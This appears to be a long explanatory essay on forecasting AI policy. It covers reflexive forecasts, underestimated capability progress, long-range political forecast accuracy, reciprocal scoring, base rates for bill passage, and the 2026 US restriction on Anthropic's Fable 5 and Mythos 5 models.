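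Real developers would probably not all react to the same forecast. If their thresholds were spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the chance of a ban would fall steadily from 0.6 to 0.1 over that range, and a forecast of about 0.46 would come true. But a forecaster might not find that number by trial and error. Announcing 0.6 would lower the chance of a ban to 0.1, correcting the forecast to 0.1 would raise the chance back to 0.6, and the corrections would never settle. Grunberg and Modigliani made a related point in 1965, when they corrected a philosopher who thought their theorem was about successive predictions converging on the truth.

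To calculate the right announcement directly, a forecaster has to know R, including how many people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters may never learn this, even when a correct prediction exists. His model includes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, forecasters who could make a correct private prediction can also make a correct public one, even if they don't know how widely people will believe it.

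When people act in line with a forecast, any of several forecasts may come true. If legislators support an AI bill only when they expect it to pass, a widely believed forecast of 90% could get it passed, and one of 10% could make it fail. Either forecast would look accurate afterward, and its score would not show whether the forecaster had understood the legislature or influenced it.

Later work has both weakened and extended the 1954 results. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) models a whole economy under uncertainty and finds that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. By contrast, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how predictions influence events.

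The 2025 proof is compatible with the example of the 0.5 threshold because it requires forecasts to match outcomes across many cases, but not in each one. A forecaster with many such bans to predict could announce 49% in four-fifths of cases and 50% in the rest. Governments would then impose bans in 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, or 50% overall. That is close to the average announcement, even though each forecast is off by either 11 or 40 percentage points. The proof is therefore of little use to someone forecasting a single ban.

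Reflexivity probably matters less for AI than these examples suggest, because it requires people with influence over the outcome to read a forecast, believe it and act on it. A probability that 49 people produced on Metaculus is unlikely to sway Congress, though a prominent forecast from a leading AI company might. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded in 1954 that the main difficulty was making a correct private prediction, and that still seems right for most forecasts about AI policy.

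### Errors inherited from capability forecasts

Forecasts of society's response often depend on forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and many of those have underestimated the pace of progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

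Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, also scored his own predictions. The table gives some of the results.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
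| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major unsolved maths problem | About 2054 (AI researchers surveyed in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most other people's but still too low, and he gives two reasons. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. Second, he misread how benchmark scores grow. When a score rises exponentially, going from 10% to 20% takes about as long as going from 2% to 4%, but he had expected something closer to a rise from 10% to 12%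 in that time.

Forecasters did better in a separate survey about 2025, which Epoch AI reviews in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low. Epoch AI described the forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, as fairly close, but a later correction to the result raised the error from about 6 points to 12.6. The larger errors were again underestimates, but "almost everyone" in Todd's title is too strong.

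A forecaster who underestimates AI progress may expect society's reaction later than it comes. Suppose someone correctly believes that governments will restrict AI about a year after it can break into well-defended computer systems unaided. If they expect that ability in 2029 but AI gains it in 2026, they will forecast restrictions for 2030, about three years too late. Similarly, anyone who didn't expect a model as capable as GPT-5.6 until 2028 had little reason to expect the White House's request in 2026.

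The error can also distort a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments have a 60% chance of restricting AI by 2028 if it gains the ability in time and a 5% chance otherwise. A forecaster who thinks AI has a 10% chance of gaining it in time should put the overall chance of restrictions at 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 10.5%. If the forecaster raises the 10% to 80%, the overall chance rises to 49%, even though their view of politics hasn't changed.

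Forecasters can reduce this problem by predicting the delay between a capability and the response, instead of the date of the response. But the delay may depend on the pace of progress. If a legislature needs 18 months to pass a law, AI may change so much in that time that the legislature has to start again.

Errors in forecasting AI capabilities don't always lead to errors in forecasting social effects. Todd judges that he and most other forecasters were right to expect AI to have had little effect on GDP and employment by this point. So a response triggered by new capabilities, such as a security restriction, may come years earlier than forecasters expected, while a response that depends on mass unemployment may not. Before correcting the date of a response, a forecaster has to decide whether people will react to new capabilities or to their economic effects.

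### How accurate long-range political forecasts have been

Some political forecasts are old enough to check against decades of events. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, almost all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

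Tetlock and colleagues compared subject specialists with well-educated people from other fields. They also calculated scores for two simple rules. One is to always predict no change. The other is to give every question the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, which nobody could have known in advance. The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Subject and period | Specialists | Others | Always the actual base rate | Always "no change" |
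|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The scores look excellent mainly because the events were rare, so comparisons within each row matter more than the scores themselves. On nuclear weapons, specialists did much better than both rules over 10 and 25 years. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to events that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the others. On borders, specialists had no advantage, and over 25 years both groups only narrowly beat the base rate.

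The success on nuclear weapons depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and they account for five of the 42 answers because two of them appeared in both rounds. Tetlock and colleagues chose matters that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and warn against drawing broad conclusions. Better conditions might also have produced better forecasts. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and couldn't choose a probability between 0 and 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero.

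AI laws may be harder to predict than the spread of nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that proliferation specialists had an advantage because the engineering requirements for a bomb are well understood, while the causes of border changes are not. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts forecasting one to five years ahead had trouble beating base rates on policy changes and leadership turnover. This result is probably more relevant to AI laws, which are policy changes. Forecasters of AI policy also disagree about which past cases are similar enough to supply a base rate.

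Long periods also make the arithmetic harder. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, independently of other years, its chance of happening at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

If a law has a constant 5% chance of passing each year, it has a 72% chance of passing within 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues found that people who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years generally raised that figure too little for longer periods. They think many of these forecasters stayed too close to their first answer. The forecasters may instead have expected the yearly chance to change, which would be reasonable for AI laws, since pressure for them may come in bursts.

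### Questions that nobody can score for decades

Even 25 years of results are little help in judging longer forecasts. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat. Proliferation specialists gave lower probabilities than the others for the first 10 years (5% against 13%) and the first 25 (11% against 18%), and scored better because no such use occurred. A nuclear war before 2007 would have given the specialists a worse average score than the others. For 100 years, the two groups gave almost the same probability (40% and 42%), so the specialists' better record doesn't help us choose between them. The final results for those forecasts won't be known until 2097.

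Many questions about AI will take decades to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, has forecast AI's effect on society by 2040 and the arrival of AGI before 2100. Forecasters can't learn from their mistakes on such questions in time to improve, and organisers can't reward the most accurate answers. It is also hard to identify the best forecasters. According to *The forecasting proficiency test*, it takes about 100 different questions to tell a consistently accurate forecaster from a lucky one, and in Tetlock's original tournament that took nine months. If each question took 25 years to settle, most forecasters would retire before their accuracy was known.

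Some questions may never get an answer. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that vague wording causes more trouble over long periods, and that even a precise forecast can become impossible to check. For instance, a government agency may stop collecting the relevant figures. A question about the share of workers whose jobs "use AI" could have both problems by 2050 if nearly all software contains AI and nobody measures its use separately.

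The usual remedy is to add short-term questions about events that would precede the distant one. A forecaster considering a treaty by 2045 could also ask whether governments will open negotiations by 2028. People who answer the early question well show that they understand current diplomacy, which is some reason to trust their longer forecasts. But people who disagree about the short term may agree about the long term, as the nuclear war forecasts show, and then a good short-term record doesn't help settle the long-term question.

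### Scoring forecasters against one another

Another approach is to reward people for predicting what other good forecasters will say. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose dividing skilled forecasters into two separate groups. Each person predicts the median answer of the other group and earns more the closer they get. Organisers can score these predictions without waiting for the event, so they can ask about the distant future and about the effects of policies that no government has adopted, such as how long a licensing law would delay AGI.

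The method relies on each forecaster expecting the others to look for the truth. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful research. Once two of them settle on any of these numbers, the third has no reason to differ. But if they know that one of them always does the careful research, and expect careful researchers to reach the same answer, the other two can win only by doing the research as well.

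This method can fail in several ways. A forecaster may leave out information that the other group lacks, because using it would move their answer further from that group's median. Large groups reduce this risk. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Friends in different groups could also agree on their answers in advance, so organisers have to keep membership anonymous. The hardest problem is a bias that forecasters expect the others to have. Karger and colleagues answer that people with strong records have usually been well calibrated, but those records come mostly from short-term questions.

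An experiment in June 2021 compared two ways of rewarding forecasters. The 1,284 participants answered ten questions on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices on June 30. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group only by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 in the accuracy group, −0.52 in the matching group and −0.34 in the control group. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group.

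The experiment suggests that when the truth is fairly easy to research and will be known within a month, paying people to match good forecasters works about as well as paying them to be right. It doesn't show that the good forecasters are right about 2050. This is a serious concern for AI because, in Todd's results, superforecasters were among those who underestimated progress the most. Prizes for matching them in early 2025 would have rewarded forecasts that were too low.

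In a second study, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters to estimate how various US policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams' answers converged, and Karger and colleagues think the resulting ranking of policies held up well in hindsight. But two teams with the same information and the same mistaken assumption would also converge, so agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend this kind of scoring as a supplement to ordinary scoring, but say the gains may be modest and limited to forecasts of one to five years.

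Questions about other people's judgments are also easy to misreport, as happened in the first report from the institute's expert panel, known as LEAP. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the closest to reality. On average, experts expected 23% to choose rapid progress. The institute originally reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but corrected the wording after criticism from the blogger titotal and others in November 2025.

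The share of a panel expected to choose an outcome differs from the probability that the outcome will be the most popular choice, just as a candidate's expected share of the vote differs from their chance of winning. A candidate whom everyone expects to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win. Similarly, one expert might be sure that 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress, and so give it almost no chance of being the most popular choice. Another might see a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23% when asked what share of the panel they expect to choose it.

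Combining forecasts across scenarios requires the probability of each scenario, and an expected share of votes can't replace it. The institute's later question about AGI avoided the confusion by asking for a probability.

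## Forecasting legislation and government restrictions

Forecasts about laws and government orders are easier to score than forecasts about most of society's other responses to AI, because a bill either becomes law by a given date or doesn't, and the date is usually only a few years away. The result is still hard to predict because most bills fail, governments can restrict AI without passing a bill, and a law can take years to come into effect.

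### Base rates and stages

The simplest estimate of a bill's chance of becoming law is the share of similar bills that did. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that US state legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023 and that 14, or 7%, became law that year. Congress enacts a smaller share of its bills. *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2017) counted 2,513 laws among nearly 70,000 bills introduced from 2001 to 2015, or less than 4%.

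Even 7% is probably too high an estimate for a broad law on the most capable AI models. Many of the 14 state laws were narrow, covering topics such as police use of AI or deepfakes in political advertising. But 7% is the chance that a single bill will pass. Legislators introduce many AI bills, so the chance that they will pass at least one is much higher. In Congress, the number of AI bills rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023.

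A forecaster can improve on the base rate by estimating each stage separately. In Congress, a bill normally has to leave committee, pass both chambers in the same form and get the president's signature. Suppose a licensing bill has a 25% chance of leaving committee. If it does, it has a 40% chance of passing both chambers, and if it passes, the president has a 90% chance of signing it. The chance that it becomes law is

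0.25 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.09, or 9%.

The 40% applies only to bills that have already left committee, which tend to have support from party leaders. A forecaster who instead used the chance of an average bill passing both chambers would count the committee obstacle twice. Forecasters can also check the estimate for each stage against past records. *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees* (Yano, Smith and Wilkerson, 2012) found that about 13% of House bills got out of committee between 1993 and 2010. An estimate of 25% for leaving committee therefore needs a reason, such as a sponsor who chairs the committee.

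The forecast should rise as the bill advances. Committee approval would raise it from 9% to 36%, and passage by both chambers would raise it to 90%. Between those steps the forecast should slowly fall, because any bill that hasn't passed when a two-year Congress ends has to start again.

A bill can still fail after the legislature passes it. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Newsom signed about 84% of the bills he received that year, so a forecaster who used that rate as the probability of signing would have received a Brier score of 0.71. Bills that large companies publicly opposed would have been a better reference class. Shortly before the veto, Newsom had also said he worried about the bill's chilling effect, which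 was a reason to lower the forecast further.

Forecasting whether part of a bill will become law also requires estimating whether that part will stay in the bill. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and the rest of the bill became law a few days later. A forecast of federal pre-emption of state AI laws based only on the budget bill's chances of passing would have been much too high.

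A bill that fails on its own can still become law as part of a larger one. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020) found that more Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own. Base rates calculated by tracking each bill's number miss these cases.

Governments can also act without a new law. If the president's administration has a 20% chance of restricting AI under existing powers, and this is independent of the bill's fate, the chance of at least one restriction is

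1 − (1 − 0.09) × (1 − 0.20) = 0.272, or about 27%.

The two routes are probably not independent. A frightening incident could make both more likely, while executive action could persuade Congress that a law is unnecessary. This dependence makes little difference in this example. The total would be 20% if the bill became law only in cases where the administration also acted, and 29% if the two never happened together. The 20% estimate for executive action matters much more, and it is harder to make because there are few precedents.

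In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney used a structured workshop to forecast whether the US government would lead a project to build advanced AI. Six professional forecasters and five policy experts studied data on comparable past innovations, discussed the question and gave estimates, which the organisers combined.

### Statistical models of bill passage

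A statistical model can learn from thousands of bills which features tend to be associated with a bill becoming law. Nay's model used each bill's text and its context, such as whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party. It represented words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar settings, and scored each sentence by whether it was more like the text of past bills that became law or of those that failed.

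Nay trained the model on earlier Congresses, tested it on every bill in the next one, and repeated this through the Congress that ended in January 2015. For newly introduced bills, context predicted better than text. With the latest information on each bill, text predicted better than context. Combining the two always worked best. The latest wording may reflect that a bill has already advanced, so the results for new bills are a better guide to how well such a model can forecast years ahead.

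Accuracy figures for these models can mislead because most bills fail. On Nay's data, predicting that every bill would fail would have been right more than 96% of the time without identifying a single law. Giving every bill the base rate of passage would have produced a Brier score of about 0.035, which looks very good but shows no skill at distinguishing between bills. A useful model has to beat that score, or at least rank the bills that pass above those that fail.

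*How Predictable Is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) applied similar methods to more than a million bills from all 50 states and Washington, DC, but predicted an earlier step, whether a bill would reach the floor of the legislature. Using text and context together improved accuracy by an average of 18% over each state's baseline. The paper reports that states enact over 30% of their bills on average, so the 7% rate for AI bills in 2023 was unusually low, although some of those bills may have passed later.

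More recent work uses large language models. *Political Actor Agent* (2024) has a language model play individual members of the House and predict their votes. It outperformed earlier methods on votes from 2021 to 2024 and also gives readable reasons. But members vote only on bills that their leaders bring to the floor, and most bills fail before that. The model may also have learned about some of the votes in training. Testing the model on bills that are still undecided avoids this problem.

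The training data for these models included few AI laws. Congress passes many minor bills, such as those naming post offices, and the features that make such bills likely to pass may not do the same for a bill that would let officials block a valuable product.

### From public support to law

Polls show large majorities in favour of regulating AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Of these, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 12% opposed strong regulation. The institute also cites an April 2025 Quinnipiac University poll in which 69% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 63% thought AI was advancing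 too quickly.

Support for regulating AI has also grown among local politicians. Hatz and colleagues surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and a similar number in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Support rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. These officials can influence state law but don't vote on it, and 57% thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years.

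Majority support often fails to produce a law. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) estimated public support for 39 policies in each US state and compared it with the state's laws. States were much more likely to have a policy when more of their residents supported it, but the law matched the majority's wishes only about half the time. Both patterns could occur if, for example, every state adopted a policy only once 65% of its residents supported it. More support would then lead to more laws, but a state with 55% support for a policy would still not have it.

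*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) found that even when about 80% of Americans favoured a change in national policy, the government made it only about 43% of the time. *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (Caughey and Warshaw, 2018), however, found that state policy moved towards public opinion over eight decades, though large changes took many years to build up.

A poll showing 73% support therefore doesn't mean a 73% chance of a law. Even Gilens and Page's 43% would be too high for most bills. That figure covers policy changes prominent enough for national pollsters to ask about, and a change counted as adopted whichever measure made it, so a particular bill in one Congress is much less likely to pass.

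Lax and Phillips found that salience, or how much attention an issue gets, was one of the strongest influences on whether policy matched public opinion. A legislator risks little by ignoring a majority if few voters will remember the issue at the next election, while a company that could lose billions has a strong incentive to follow each amendment. They also found that interest groups had more effect on whether mismatches leaned liberal or conservative than on how common they were.

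The Center for AI Safety reports that Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, lost a congressional primary in 2026 after political groups on opposing sides of the debate over AI regulation spent heavily on the race. Other legislators may notice his defeat, though one loss doesn't show that the money decided the result.

Poll questions are also vaguer than bills. Someone who wants "heavily regulated" AI may oppose a particular licence fee or a new federal agency. Local officials' support varied widely by policy. Across the two surveys, 72% supported rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair, while only 24% thought a universal basic income would be beneficial. A forecaster should look for polls on a bill's main provisions and use them to adjust the estimated chance that the bill passes each stage, not treat them as the forecast itself.

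### What the expert panel expected

In the ninth wave of its survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when the US, UK or EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave a 50% chance by 2030.

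These figures imply a fairly steady yearly risk. If each date means the end of that year, the chance of a first restriction is about 11% a year until 2028, 18% a year in 2029 and 2030, and 16% a year after that. The calculation treats the medians as one person's view, so it is approximate.

Panellists who expected an early restriction pointed to Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic had voluntarily withheld from the public. They took this as evidence that AI was already dangerously capable. Panellists who expected a later restriction argued that governments have less need to act when companies hold back their own models, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company can release it.

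The same survey suggests that many experts expect governments to impose a restriction without a major AI disaster happening first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, they gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, far below the 50% chance of a restriction by 2030.

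### The June 2026 directive

The directive against Anthropic's models came two days after the survey closed. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 but offered Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations. Amazon's chief executive warned officials about a jailbreak on June 11. The next day the administration pressed Anthropic to act. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

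Anthropic said the order arrived at 5:21 that evening. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that officials reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

A forecaster would have had little reason to expect this from existing law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the Commerce Department used a type of letter that tells one company it needs a licence for particular exports. The department relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule meant to keep products from reaching foreign military intelligence services.

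The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had advised that letting foreigners use software remotely did not count as exporting it. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought the department lacked it.

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for the government to examine new models before release. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, quotes Trump's promise in the order not to create a mandatory licensing requirement in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). A customer with employees in Canada challenged the directive in court, but only after it had taken effect.

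The Metaculus question *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023) covered a similar possibility, that the US would restrict foreign access to generative AI services before 2026. The estimate from 93 forecasters was 1.9%. The US imposed no such restriction in that period, so the estimate scored extremely well, but the directive came less than six months after the deadline. When technology and politics are changing quickly, a low probability for one period is weak evidence about the next.

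The Commerce Department removed the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 it exempted trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5, and Bove reports that more than 100 US companies and agencies regained access. On June 30 it lifted the restrictions on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

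The directive did not count towards the institute's question because Fable 5 was already public. If the same order had come four days earlier, on June 8, the question would probably have resolved as yes. That is an uncomfortably small difference for an eight-year forecast, but any other rule would have borderline cases too.

### Whether the limited release of GPT-5.6 counted

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came closer to meeting the institute's criteria. Its limited release began on June 26, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* dates the public release to July 9. The government had therefore delayed its initial public release by 13 days over security concerns.

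The institute's criterion refers to a directive, but OpenAI received a request, so on the wording alone GPT-5.6 probably does not count. No later US action clearly counts either. The institute wrote that it would monitor news about GPT-5.6, but its next survey report, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026), does not address the question.

There is a reasonable case for counting it. The Center for American Progress argues that the order against Anthropic implicitly threatened other developers, making their later cooperation voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by an author at the Foundation for American Innovation, concludes after the two cases that the author's earlier prediction that the voluntary system would work as compulsory licensing was correct. If companies now comply because they expect an order otherwise, the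 government may control releases for years without issuing one. The institute's question could then resolve as no even though the panellists who expected strong government control were right.

Secrecy makes such control hard to measure. The administration reportedly finished its framework for examining models in August but did not publish it. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Forecasters can handle this by asking separate questions about formal orders, requests that a company confirms, and delays longer than a set number of days. Delays are the easiest to observe, but their cause may remain disputed.

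### Market prices and the end of the directive

Prediction markets soon offered bets on when the Fable restrictions would end. The table shows some of the prices. The mid-June figures come from the prediction market Kalshi, and the late-June figures come from Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* (2026). Outcomes are judged by the plain wording of each question.

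| Event | When priced | Price | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access restored before July 1 | Mid-June | 57% | No | 0.32 |
| Access restored before July 10 | Mid-June | 67% | Yes | 0.11 |
| Access restored before July 17 | Mid-June | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
| Ban on foreign users lifted by June 30 | Late June | 14% | Yes | 0.74 |
| US users regain access by June 30 | Late June | 26% | No | 0.07 |

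Kalshi's traders were right that access to Fable would probably return within weeks, but narrowly wrong in giving a 57% chance that it would return *before* July 1, since it returned on that day. Mowshowitz had reported in another article 60% odds of a return *by* July 1, which did happen.

The late-June prices were wrong about how the restrictions would end. Traders gave US users a 26% chance of regaining access by June 30, but put only a 14% chance on the ban on foreigners ending by then. Mowshowitz inferred that Anthropic might start checking customers' identities, which would let Americans back in while the ban on foreigners remained. Instead, the government dropped the ban for everyone on June 30, and Anthropic switched the model back on a day later.

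These prices may also have reflected the opinions of very few people. Struct (2026), a site that tracks prediction markets, recorded only 14 traders and $334 of trading for one version of the question about foreign users. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* showed about $5,800 in visible orders and warned that small trades could move the price. Five related prices about a single episode cannot show how well markets forecast AI policy, but they show why forecasters should check the amount of trading and the exact deadline before relying on a price.

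### When an enacted law takes effect

A law's requirements can be delayed after it passes. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply from August 2, 2026, with another year for AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules. On July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months.

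In 2023, a forecaster should have predicted that the EU would pass an AI law by the end of 2024. Predicting whether companies would have to follow the law's high-risk rules by the end of 2026 also required allowing for a postponement. Suppose the law had a 90% chance of passing in time and, if it passed, a 70% chance of keeping its original start date. The chance of the rules applying on time would then be 0.90 × 0.70 = 63%.

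Legislators outside the EU have also delayed AI laws. In 2025, Colorado's legislators postponed the start of their state's AI law from February to June 2026. The long period between enactment and application gives companies time to argue that they can't comply and governments time to change their minds. It may also become clear during this period that officials haven't written the technical standards companies need.

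Some rules take effect quickly, however. The Digital Omnibus also banned AI apps that create fake nude images of people, starting December 2, 2026, about four months after the amendment took effect. A narrow ban on something few people defend needs less preparation than a system of checks for thousands of products. Each duty in a law may therefore need its own forecast, and its enforcement needs a separate forecast.

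### US federal bills in December 2026

By August 2026, members of Congress had proposed several AI bills. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security testing of the most advanced systems (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents.

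Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as they stood in early December, when none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
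- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harm their models cause. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

The congressional calendar made quick passage very unlikely. The Congress elected in 2024 ends on January 3, 2027, when its unfinished bills expire. Sponsors can reintroduce them, but they will have to go through committee again. The estimated probability of passage by the end of 2026 should therefore be close to zero. The probability for 2028 depends mainly on who controls the next Congress and whether AI stays prominent enough to get floor time.

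Even after a new law passes, it might not lead to a blocked release for some time. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in July 2027, they would start in January 2029. To restrict an initial release before then, the US will probably have to use existing powers.

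## Historical precedents for restraining a technology

Governments have been regulating advanced AI for only a few years, so forecasters also look at how societies treated earlier technologies. Strict limits on AI are more likely if societies have often delayed or given up valuable technologies that alarmed them. People who disagree about how common such restraint has been often cite the same cases.

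### Reference-class forecasting

Reference-class forecasting is a systematic way of starting from a base rate. Planners use it mostly to predict the cost of large construction projects. Bent Flyvbjerg describes three steps in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013): the forecaster chooses a class of similar cases, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and compares the new case with that distribution. The class has to be broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough that the cases are comparable.

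To forecast whether AI will be restrained, a forecaster chooses comparable technologies, counts how many were restrained, and adjusts for the ways AI differs from them. The forecaster has to define restraint, including how long it must last and where it must apply. If one country bans a type of AI and another builds it, people in the first country may be unable to use it, but it will still exist. A forecast of whether AGI will arrive therefore needs cases in which every major economy restrained a technology, which are much rarer than cases in which one did.

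There are also few historical cases. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian dam, recommends starting with at least 20 to 30 past projects. Debates about AI usually rely on a handful of technologies, and four of them illustrate most of the difficulties.

### Four technologies

Opposition to nuclear power came mainly from fear of accidents and radiation. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the resistance to 1964, when a planned plant at Bodega Bay in California was abandoned, and describes local opposition growing into national movements. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy has generated none since 1990. In 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, Germany decided to close its reactors, and it shut the last one in 2023. But France still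 gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, and the US nearly a fifth.

American regulators made nuclear plants expensive without ever banning them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that safety oversight raised US construction costs tenfold. Costs had been falling as builders gained experience, until regulation and public opposition grew around 1970. Utilities then built fewer plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper.

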